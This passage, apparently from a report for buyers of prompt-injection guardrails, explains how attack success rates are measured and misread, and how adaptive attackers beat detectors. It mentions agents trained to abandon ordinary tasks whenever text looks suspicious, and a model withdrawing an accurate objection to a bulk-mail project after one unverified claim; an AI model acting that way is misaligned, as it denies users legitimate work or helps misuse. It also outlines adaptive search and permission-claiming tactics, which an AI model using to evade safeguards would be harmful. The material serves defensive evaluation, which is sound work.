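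A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent has stopped being useful. After training to imitate examples based on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the attacker in only six of the 40 tasks, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks with no attack in them fell from 40% to 15%. He and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can teach an agent to give up whenever a text looks suspicious. With PIPETTE's full training method, which also gives the agent feedback on individual words, the model completed 41% of the ordinary tasks.

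### What the rate is an estimate of

Dreadnode's 85% for Llama Scout, the contest's 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 47.5% implied by 19 tasks out of 40 are all called attack success rates, but they don't show that Llama Scout is 170 times easier to attack than Opus 4.5. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when two such rates can be meaningfully compared. They all work for Microsoft, which makes PyRIT and sells red-teaming software, so their argument applies to their employer's products as well.

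Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) like the result of a medical trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive, doctors care about that number mainly as evidence about future patients. The trial estimates the survival rate in the wider population, which statisticians call the "estimand". For red teaming, the estimand is the probability that an attack achieves its goal. To define it, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and in what proportions, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model.

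Two attack success rates can support a comparison if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities they estimate are worth comparing. A new drug's two-year survival rate, for example, shouldn't be compared with an old drug's three-year rate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures the quantity it is meant to estimate. Larger samples and error bars can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

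Product reports often rank categories of risk using success rates that aren't comparable. A report might show that a system is more vulnerable to requests for adult content than to requests for help with crime. But if the testers didn't match the prompts for difficulty, the adult-content prompts may simply have been harder to refuse.

### One attempt or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' clearest example concerns two jailbreak methods. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported that the method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

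GCG produced one final answer for each request. Generation Exploitation produced 392, eight at each of 49 model settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. In effect, the newer method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, compared with one for GCG.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

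1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts (*p* = 0.01), trying it 392 times (*K* = 392) and counting any success can raise its ASR to 98% without any improvement in the attack.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The 392-attempt figure may be the better estimate for an attacker who can retry freely, while the single-attempt figure suits one whom the operator will block after a failure, so comparing the two figures is a mistake.

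The formula also can't convert an average single-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts, because *p* differs between goals. Suppose two systems both have an average rate of 1%. On the first, each attempt at any goal has a 1% chance of success, while on the second, attempts always succeed for one goal in 100 and never for the rest. After 392 attempts per goal, the attacker achieves about 98% of the goals on the first system and 1% on the second.

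The contest results show this kind of unevenness. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If the attempts had been spread equally and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They did so in 35%. The attempts weren't spread equally, but much of the gap is probably because some scenarios were much easier than others.

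Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they reran part of the Generation Exploitation study. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, left the single-attempt ASR at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. But it raised the ASR for at least one success in 49 attempts, because it gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none.

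They then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a vendor that sells a sophisticated attack engine should be able to show that the engine outperforms sending the same plain request 50 times.

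### Goals that are not harmful

A test can also lack measurement validity because its goals don't represent what the operator wants to prevent. The 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

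A product that comes with a standard list of goals can cause the same problem for a buyer. A bank may want its assistant to discuss fraud so that customers can recognise it, but a test that counts every such answer as a successful attack will make the assistant look unsafe.

### When the judge is wrong

Testers usually need software to judge thousands of answers. Like a detector, this software has a recall, or true positive rate (TPR), and a false positive rate (FPR), but here the "positives" are successful attacks. If α is the true attack success probability, the ASR that the judge will report on average is:

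E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

This version assumes one attempt per goal and the same error rates for every goal. Chouldechova and colleagues apply it to two equally vulnerable systems, with α = 50% for both. The judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet it reports an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Equal judge accuracy on both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

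The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

As with detectors, false positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% will report 5.9%. Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose no attack on a system ever succeeds, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of the system's answers as successes. If those errors are independent, a tool that makes 392 attempts per goal and counts the goal as met after one success will report an ASR of 98%.

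A tester who has people label a sample of answers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the two-system example, this gives 50% for both systems. The tester needs a separate sample for each system because the error rates may differ.

### How far judges disagree

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight existing judges on the same answers. The researchers first sent 660 jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o mini, removed the answers that contained a refusal and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it clearly and completely. By that rule, 22% of the 330 answers were successes.

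The judges' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. Their published precision and recall also let us calculate the ASR each would have reported. The table shows this ASR for six of the judges, named after the studies that used them.

| Judge | Accuracy | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|
| I-FSJ (uses Llama Guard) | 78% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | about 8% |
| HarmBench (a prompted language model) | 80% | 34% |
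| ADC (a classifier trained for the task) | 80% | 35% |
| PastTense | 69% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 92% |
| *Human labels* | | *22%* |

A vendor could report a success rate anywhere from 0% to 92% for these attacks, depending on which judge it chose. The judges' accuracy figures would not help a buyer much in spotting this, because the first four judges are about equally accurate but give success rates from 0% to 35%. I-FSJ's judge recognised none of the successful attacks, yet it was right about 78% of the answers because 78% of them were failures.

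The judges disagree partly because they define a successful attack differently. Llama Guard checks for content that breaks a safety policy, while JailbreakRadar's judge tends to count any willing answer, even if it doesn't contain what the attacker asked for. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer. They also made the test harder by leaving out refusals, which most judges recognise easily, so the spread would probably be narrower on a full set of answers. Their own judge, JailMeter, scored 97%, but they had designed it around the same rule as the human labels. They warn that an attacker might be able to manipulate it, as with any judge that relies on a language model.

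Tests of agents can avoid part of this problem, since a program can check whether an email was sent or a file changed. The tester still has to decide which outcomes matter. In the 2026 contest, about 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action. Its ASR was 8.5% because the agent's final answer also had to pass other checks, such as hiding the action from the user, and it did so in roughly half of those cases. A company that mainly fears losing a contract would want the 16% figure, because it would lose the contract whether or not the employee noticed.

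### When no rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red teaming only aims to show that a flaw exists or to find an unexpected kind of failure, and one confirmed example is enough for that. For example, Microsoft could see that it had a flaw to fix without knowing how often the EchoLeak email worked.

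## What happens when the attacker adapts to the guardrail?

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, as when a criminal whose email is blocked writes another one. Most of the detection rates above come from static tests, which use attacks collected without regard to the product under test. Researchers who let the attacker adapt have usually got past the same products, often within 100 attempts.

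### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the results of attacks on 12 defences. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop nearly every attack. The team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, and three train the model on known attacks. Four are detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a secret string that a model has to repeat.

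The team defined three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which include scores at one level and only the final answer at the other. The team also gave its attackers ample computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how efficiently.

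An automated search attacked eight of the defences on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. One language model wrote injections, the agent ran with each of them in its data, and another model graded from 1 to 10 how close each came to succeeding. The first model then used the grades and the agent's responses to write new versions, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. In the tests of detectors, the search also had access to the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text.

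The table shows results for seven of these defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard injection. The number of attempts is the median across scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Attempts to first success | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
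| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%.

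For the remaining four defences, the team trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. It achieved 98% of its goals against RPO, a prompt-based defence against jailbreaks, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. It also got past both StruQ, another trained defence, and DataSentinel every time. The team checked each successful attack by hand to make sure the scoring software hadn't wrongly counted it as a success.

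Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because an injection can't change that plan in most of AgentDojo's scenarios.

### What the detectors added

The paper reports a success rate above 90% for the search against Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, though two of those figures round to 90%. With no defence, the rate was 100%. The detectors raised the median number of attempts from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is still very few for a program.

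PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. This drop is consistent with the false alarms that Liu found on clean tool results. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still resist attacks if they were tuned to a false positive rate that customers could accept.

Many of the successful injections weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user's instructions, so they may fall outside Prompt Guard 2's definition of an attack.

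The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, with or without a detector, so any guardrail tested this way would appear to stop everything. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, both against GPT-5 Mini alone and with Prompt Guard added. Model Armor reduced the success rate to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. Some of that resistance might disappear with a larger budget, since the team expects that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too.

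Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. However, the adaptive attacks also got past several guardrails combined.

### People against the search

Alongside the automated tests, the team ran a competition with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants wrote injections on a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether each attempt had worked. Nobody told them whether a defence was running. They produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 69 against MELON and hundreds against the detectors.

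People and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of the search, which would probably have done better with several runs. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The competition also ran some challenges both with and without Prompt Guard 2. For five of the six models tested, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector in place. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8% with it and 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so many probably resubmitted versions of an attack that already worked, which would distort the rate. But the results show no sign that Prompt Guard 2 made attacks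 harder.

MELON did better on this measure, lowering the rate for five of six models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Each comparison paired only one user task with one attacker goal, so the results are weak evidence about other tasks.

### Learning from failed attempts

Other teams have had similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight defences they tested, with an attack success rate above 50% against each (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

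An adaptive attacker makes many attempts, and repetition alone can raise the success rate, as the 392-attempt example showed. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests how much learning matters by comparing attackers that could remember their earlier attempts with attackers that couldn't. Both had up to 15 attempts at the same three scenarios. The attackers with a memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without one succeeded in none.

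Their main benchmark, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, has 21 scenarios. Three models took turns as attacker and defender. The attacker saw the defender's earlier responses and whether each attempt had worked, while the defender had no record of earlier attempts.

| Defending model | ASR after one round | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
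| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, according to Jain and colleagues. Success was still rising when the contests ended, so it hadn't reached a limit by round 15. The defenders had no tools and no separate guardrail, so these rates reflect the models' own resistance.

Some models did much worse in particular scenarios than on average. When the task was to keep a password secret, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 contests and beat each of the other models in only one. In another scenario, Gemini accepted a forged change to a paper's review score in 8 of 15 contests, and the other two models never did. The same pattern appeared in larger follow-up tests. An attacker who can choose what to attack will look for scenarios like these, so a buyer should consider the worst results as well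 as the average.

The researchers tested a simple defence, a paragraph telling the model to trust the main task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack in two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, but made no difference in the password scenario, where attackers succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without it.

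### Current models with and without safeguards

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has unusually detailed figures on prompt injection, including separate results with and without guardrails. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

On a fixed set of attacks that Gray Swan collected from its public contests, attackers had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic itself warns that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security.

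Anthropic therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the latest version on 40 coding scenarios, then tested it on the same scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran the test with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The table shows the results for models in their thinking mode.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
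|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four fifths of the attempts that would have succeeded against Opus 5, yet Shade still broke every scenario. The probes make a large difference against an attacker who gets one attempt, but almost none against one who gets 200. They also helped Sonnet 5 far less than the other models, so a buyer can't assume a guardrail will add the same protection to every model.

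Another of Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5.1 easier to attack. When its classifiers flag a request as possibly involving dangerous cyber or biology work, they can pass it to an older model. In this test, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. All of Shade's successful attacks came through those responses, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers would have missed this weakness.

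Attacks succeeded much less often outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, and the probes didn't change the rate. In 110 browser scenarios, attacks worked on 2.6% of attempts without safeguards and never worked with Anthropic's strongest set, which also checks proposed tool calls. But testers had developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

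Attacks that work on one model often fail on another. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks, the sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model.

The success rate of attacks on earlier Claude models depended heavily on the number of attempts. In tests on a graphical interface, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, VentureBeat reports. Safeguards reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

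VentureBeat contrasts these figures with OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. The card's only section on prompt injection gives a score for robustness against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Such a score can't show how the system would hold up against an attacker who kept trying.

Anthropic's figures don't cover guardrails from other vendors. If Anthropic's injection probes read the model's activations, as its probes for dangerous content do, an outside product placed in front of Claude couldn't copy them. The closest evidence for outside products is the GPT-5 Mini test, in which Prompt Guard added no protection against the search and PIGuard blocked about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

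### Attackers who can't see the score

Vendors can fairly object that the automated search used the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker wouldn't see. An attacker who has the score can tell when a failed attempt came close, but a plain refusal reveals much less. Someone who sends an injection by email may not even learn whether the agent read it.

Keeping the score secret is impossible for some products. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and test as many attacks as they like on their own computer, unnoticed. An attacker might also be able to practise against a commercial guardrail by opening a customer account.

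Attackers can also succeed without seeing scores. The people in the competition didn't see them, though they did see the agent's reasoning, which an outsider sending email wouldn't. Biswas built a deliberately weak automatic attacker that reworded known injections. It had no access to the detectors' internals or training data and made only four versions of each injection, but it still got genuine injections past public detectors.

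Knowing how the defence works helps the attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of its paper and code. Secrecy therefore gave MELON some protection, but most attacks succeeded anyway.

### Limits on attempts and money

Another objection is that a company would notice and ban someone who attacked it hundreds of times. Anthropic says of its own tests that real attackers usually know less about the target system, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, almost nobody succeeded on the first attempt.

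Remembering past attempts can also help the defender. In another of their experiments, attackers succeeded in 57% of contests when the defending model started afresh each time, and in 31% when it could see the earlier rounds. An operator that links a user's attempts may get a similar benefit.

Some defences fail only after many attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds by an automated attacker that could see only the system's responses. The strongest defences that relied on a model lasted between 247 and 277 rounds before they leaked nearly everything they were protecting. A tester who stopped after 200 failed attempts would have reported that these defences worked. An operator could have stopped the attacks by banning the attacker after 100 failures.

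Bans work best against direct attacks, where the attacker has an account. They are much less effective against indirect injection, because an attacker who sends emails can switch to a new address. The attacker can also test attacks on a private copy of the system and send only one that works. As Anthropic notes, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes, so the attacker doesn't need many attempts against any one person.

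It is harder to judge how much effort these attacks take. Nasr and colleagues did not try to make theirs efficient, but the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. A small criminal group could manage that many, at least when it can test using its own account. Training an attacker such as Shade takes more skill and preparation, and Anthropic describes the latest version as a stress test rather than a model of the attackers it expects. A shop's chat assistant probably won't face such an attacker, but an agent that can move money might.

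### Defences that have changed since

Nasr and colleagues tested the products as they were in 2025, and vendors may have improved them since, so the 90% figure for Model Armor isn't a reliable estimate for the version on sale now. Updates can make a large difference. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment succeeded on 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set.

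Before Gray Swan retrained its attacker, Shade, it succeeded on only 0.39% of attempts against Opus 5 with probes and broke 11 of the 40 coding scenarios. The retrained version succeeded on 18.2% of attempts and broke all 40 scenarios, although neither the model nor its probes had become worse. If a vendor updates its guardrail but tests it with last year's attack, the results may not show how well the guardrail handles newer attacks.

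Some developers now build adaptation into a guardrail's training. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for web agents trained this way. An attacker searches for injections that get past the guard, the developers train the guard on them, and the attacker starts again on the new version. Research on image classifiers supports this approach. Nasr and colleagues point out that training classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed, while training them on attacks generated as training went on gave real protection, though only against the kinds of attack included.

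DataSentinel shows why that limit matters. Its developers trained it in a similar loop, but Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model that eventually steered the protected model about as well as if DataSentinel hadn't been there. The attacker did badly at first, then found a few injections that partly worked and quickly refined them.

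## Why can a sound evaluation fail as evidence of security?

DataSentinel's developers reported that it missed at most 7% of existing attacks, and there is no reason to think they miscounted. Nasr and colleagues then got past it every time. Both results can be right, because Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks to beat DataSentinel rather than reusing existing ones.

Evaluation validity is the degree to which a test score measures what the testers say it measures, on the population they say it covers. Security validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim that a product will stop a stated attacker, including one who adapts. Neither term is standard. The distinction comes partly from measurement theory, which deals with whether a score captures the intended quantity, and partly from security practice, which deals with what happens when someone wants the system to fail.

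Some tests lack evaluation validity. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a defence could use the same language model as the test's judge and reject every answer the judge would mark as unsafe. It would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many dangerous answers. Fixing the judge, the sample and the error bars would make the score accurate, but it still wouldn't be evidence of how the defence performs against an attacker who wasn't in the test.

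### The average attack and the best attack

Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that attack *x* gets past a detector. A benchmark uses attacks from a fixed collection *D* and estimates the average:

average miss rate = E[*m*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

For a detector with a recall of 98%, this average is 2%. A security claim concerns a different set, *A*, which contains every attack that the stated attacker could find with their access and budget. The attacker needs only the best one:

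worst case = max *m*(*x*), with *x* in *A*

If *A* contains a single attack that always gets through, the worst-case attack success rate is 100%, whatever the average rate over *D*. That attack may not be in *D*. Adding more attacks of the same kind to *D* makes the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the worst case.

The gap does little harm when nobody chooses the inputs to cause errors. If a post office's handwriting reader misreads 2% of envelopes this month, it will probably misread about 2% next month too, since people don't study the machine to find handwriting it can't read. Attackers do study detectors. They drop the attacks that a detector catches and keep the ones it misses, so installing the detector changes the attacks it will face. Better data can reduce the unintended drop in accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but no data collected in advance can include the attacks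 that people will write in response to the finished product.

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, describes a related problem with software that detects intruders on computer networks. They argued that machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training data, as in product recommendations, but that researchers were using it for the much harder task of finding attacks unlike any in that data. In a closed world, every input belongs to a category that the training data covers. A company's network can receive inputs outside those categories, and so can the inbox of an agent that reads suppliers' emails.

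The size of *A* depends on what the attacker knows. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the whole system except the key (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". By the same reasoning, a guardrail vendor can keep its detector secret but should test it as if attackers had a copy.

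Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change, but most detectors have nothing like a key. The vendor keeps the detector itself secret and can't quickly replace it if someone works out what it misses. DataSentinel has something like a key, the random string that its model must repeat, but attackers got past it without learning the string.

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for a stricter standard, under which a defence has to face the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. A weaker standard is enough for many buyers. A shop might state that its attacker is a casual customer who will spend one evening trying. This makes *A* much smaller, but *A* still includes attacks that the customer will think of only after seeing the first few fail.

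Nobody can list everything in *A*, even for a weak attacker. Rando and colleagues compare language models with image classifiers, for which researchers often limited the attacker to changing each pixel by a tiny amount. That limit was artificial, but it let researchers compare defences on the same well-defined problem. An attack on a language model can be any text. The best attacker can therefore achieve at least as many goals as a red team does, so a team that achieves 40 of 100 goals has shown that at least 40 are within reach. If the team achieves none, it has shown only that its own methods failed.

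### What a clean record supports

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the worst may not have happened yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't prove that the password is safe or refute someone who insists that a thief will guess it eventually.

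Herley concludes that evidence can count against one common kind of security claim but not another. A single successful injection disproves the claim that a guardrail is enough to stop prompt injection. But evidence can't disprove the claim that a company isn't secure without a guardrail, because a company with no guardrail and no incidents may simply have been lucky so far. Herley worries that organisations keep adding measures because of such claims and never find a reason to remove one.

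Even comparing companies with and without a guardrail may reveal little about whether it works. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure helped. A backup measure may also make no visible difference until the main one fails, just as lifeboats don't help passengers unless the ship sinks. A customer therefore learns very little about a product from a first year without incidents.

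Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because the vendor can always say that a failed attacker wasn't motivated enough or that a successful one was too motivated. A vendor could instead claim that an attacker who sees only the agent's replies, with 200 attempts at each of 100 listed goals, will achieve no more than five of them. If a capable red team tries hard to refute that claim and fails, the buyer has a reason to believe it, though not proof.

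*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* found that all the defences relying on a model eventually broke. But a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks by the paper's automated attacker. If future attacks resembled those 15,000 and were independent, the true leak rate would be below about 0.02%, at 95% confidence. This unusually strong result is good evidence of security against that attacker. A different attacker might look for a way to make the model disclose a secret in a form that the filter doesn't recognise, and the 0.02% figure doesn't measure how likely that is to work.

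### A hundred tries at a 98% detector

Suppose a detector really does catch 98% of a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker makes 100 tries, each drawn at random from the same set. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

An attacker has an even chance of getting past the detector within 35 tries, without learning anything from the failures. If an attempt does get through, the model may still refuse to obey it.

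Real attempts are rarely independent, and the outcome also depends on what the operator does after a flag. The table keeps the 98% detector and changes the other assumptions.

| Situation | Chance that at least one try gets through |
|---|---|
| 100 independent tries | 87% |
| 100 copies of one randomly chosen attack | 2% |
| 10 techniques, each reworded 10 times, with rewordings always treated alike | 18% |
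| One account, banned after its first flag | 2% |
| One account, banned after its third flag | 6% |
| 34 accounts, each banned after its third flag | 87% |
| One attack that already worked on a private copy of the detector | Almost 100% |

Dependence between attempts lowers the figure when the attacker repeats the same idea, because the detector keeps making the same decision, but raises it when the attacker learns from failures. In the last row, which is the extreme case of learning, all the attacker's failed attempts happened in private. The operator therefore sees one email and no suspicious pattern, and the 98% no longer applies to the attack that arrives.

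An attacker can also apply what it learns from one goal to the next. In one experiment in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an automated attacker kept a database of strategies, and updating it during the test helped with later goals. In the paper's main results, a larger attack budget weakened even the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

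Getting 34 accounts is difficult if each one requires a verified company and a payment card, but an attacker who works by email needs only 34 addresses.

Bans also hit innocent users. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has an 88% chance of being flagged at least three times. A permanent limit of three flags would eventually ban most regular users. An operator could instead ban anyone flagged three times in one day. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would have about a 0.013% chance of being banned each day, so a company with 10,000 such users would still ban one or two of them daily. In practice, false positives cluster, so the banned users would often be people whose work resembles an attack, such as security staff. An attacker who knew the rule could stay under the limit by sending two attacks a day, completing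 100 attempts in 50 days.

Alerts help only if someone reads them. In the earlier example with 100 attacks among a million requests, a reviewer faced about 51 false alerts for each real one and could easily miss a single attack. Several flags from the same account in one afternoon are much more informative than a single flag, so grouping alerts by sender makes them more useful. An attack from the table's last row may produce no alert.

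### What a severe test leaves out

An adaptive test can fail as evidence in the opposite direction. It may show that a determined attacker will get past the product without showing a buyer whether the product stops everyday attacks or how often it interrupts customers.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last section are an example. The adaptive search beat both Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor in 90% of scenarios. But AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded only about half as often with Protect AI's detector as with Model Armor, and the agent completed about a third fewer of users' tasks. A company that mostly faces copied attacks has to weigh that extra protection against the drop in completed tasks, and it would miss this tradeoff if it looked only at the adaptive search results.

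Researchers also tend to run resource-intensive attacks on small, difficult samples. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on a small Qwen model. But the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, while the main static test had 420 cases. The choice of cases may explain part of the increase, and the 41.8% figure does not predict how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

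Buyers therefore need both kinds of evidence, and testers can plan to collect both. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions against a policy. The attacker knows the policy and adapts to it. The testers also record how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks the user for approval and how much delay the checks add.

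### What criminals typed

Evidence about ordinary attackers is scarce because they don't usually publish their prompts. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group released an analysis of prompt logs and other files from users of AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, many of whom used the tools for crime. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

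The original report, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, describes users who usually got a model to comply by claiming to have permission. Some split a job into pieces that looked harmless separately. The report describes no sophisticated technique for tricking a model. In one case, the model raised an accurate objection to a man's bulk-mail project, then withdrew it after he made a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from.

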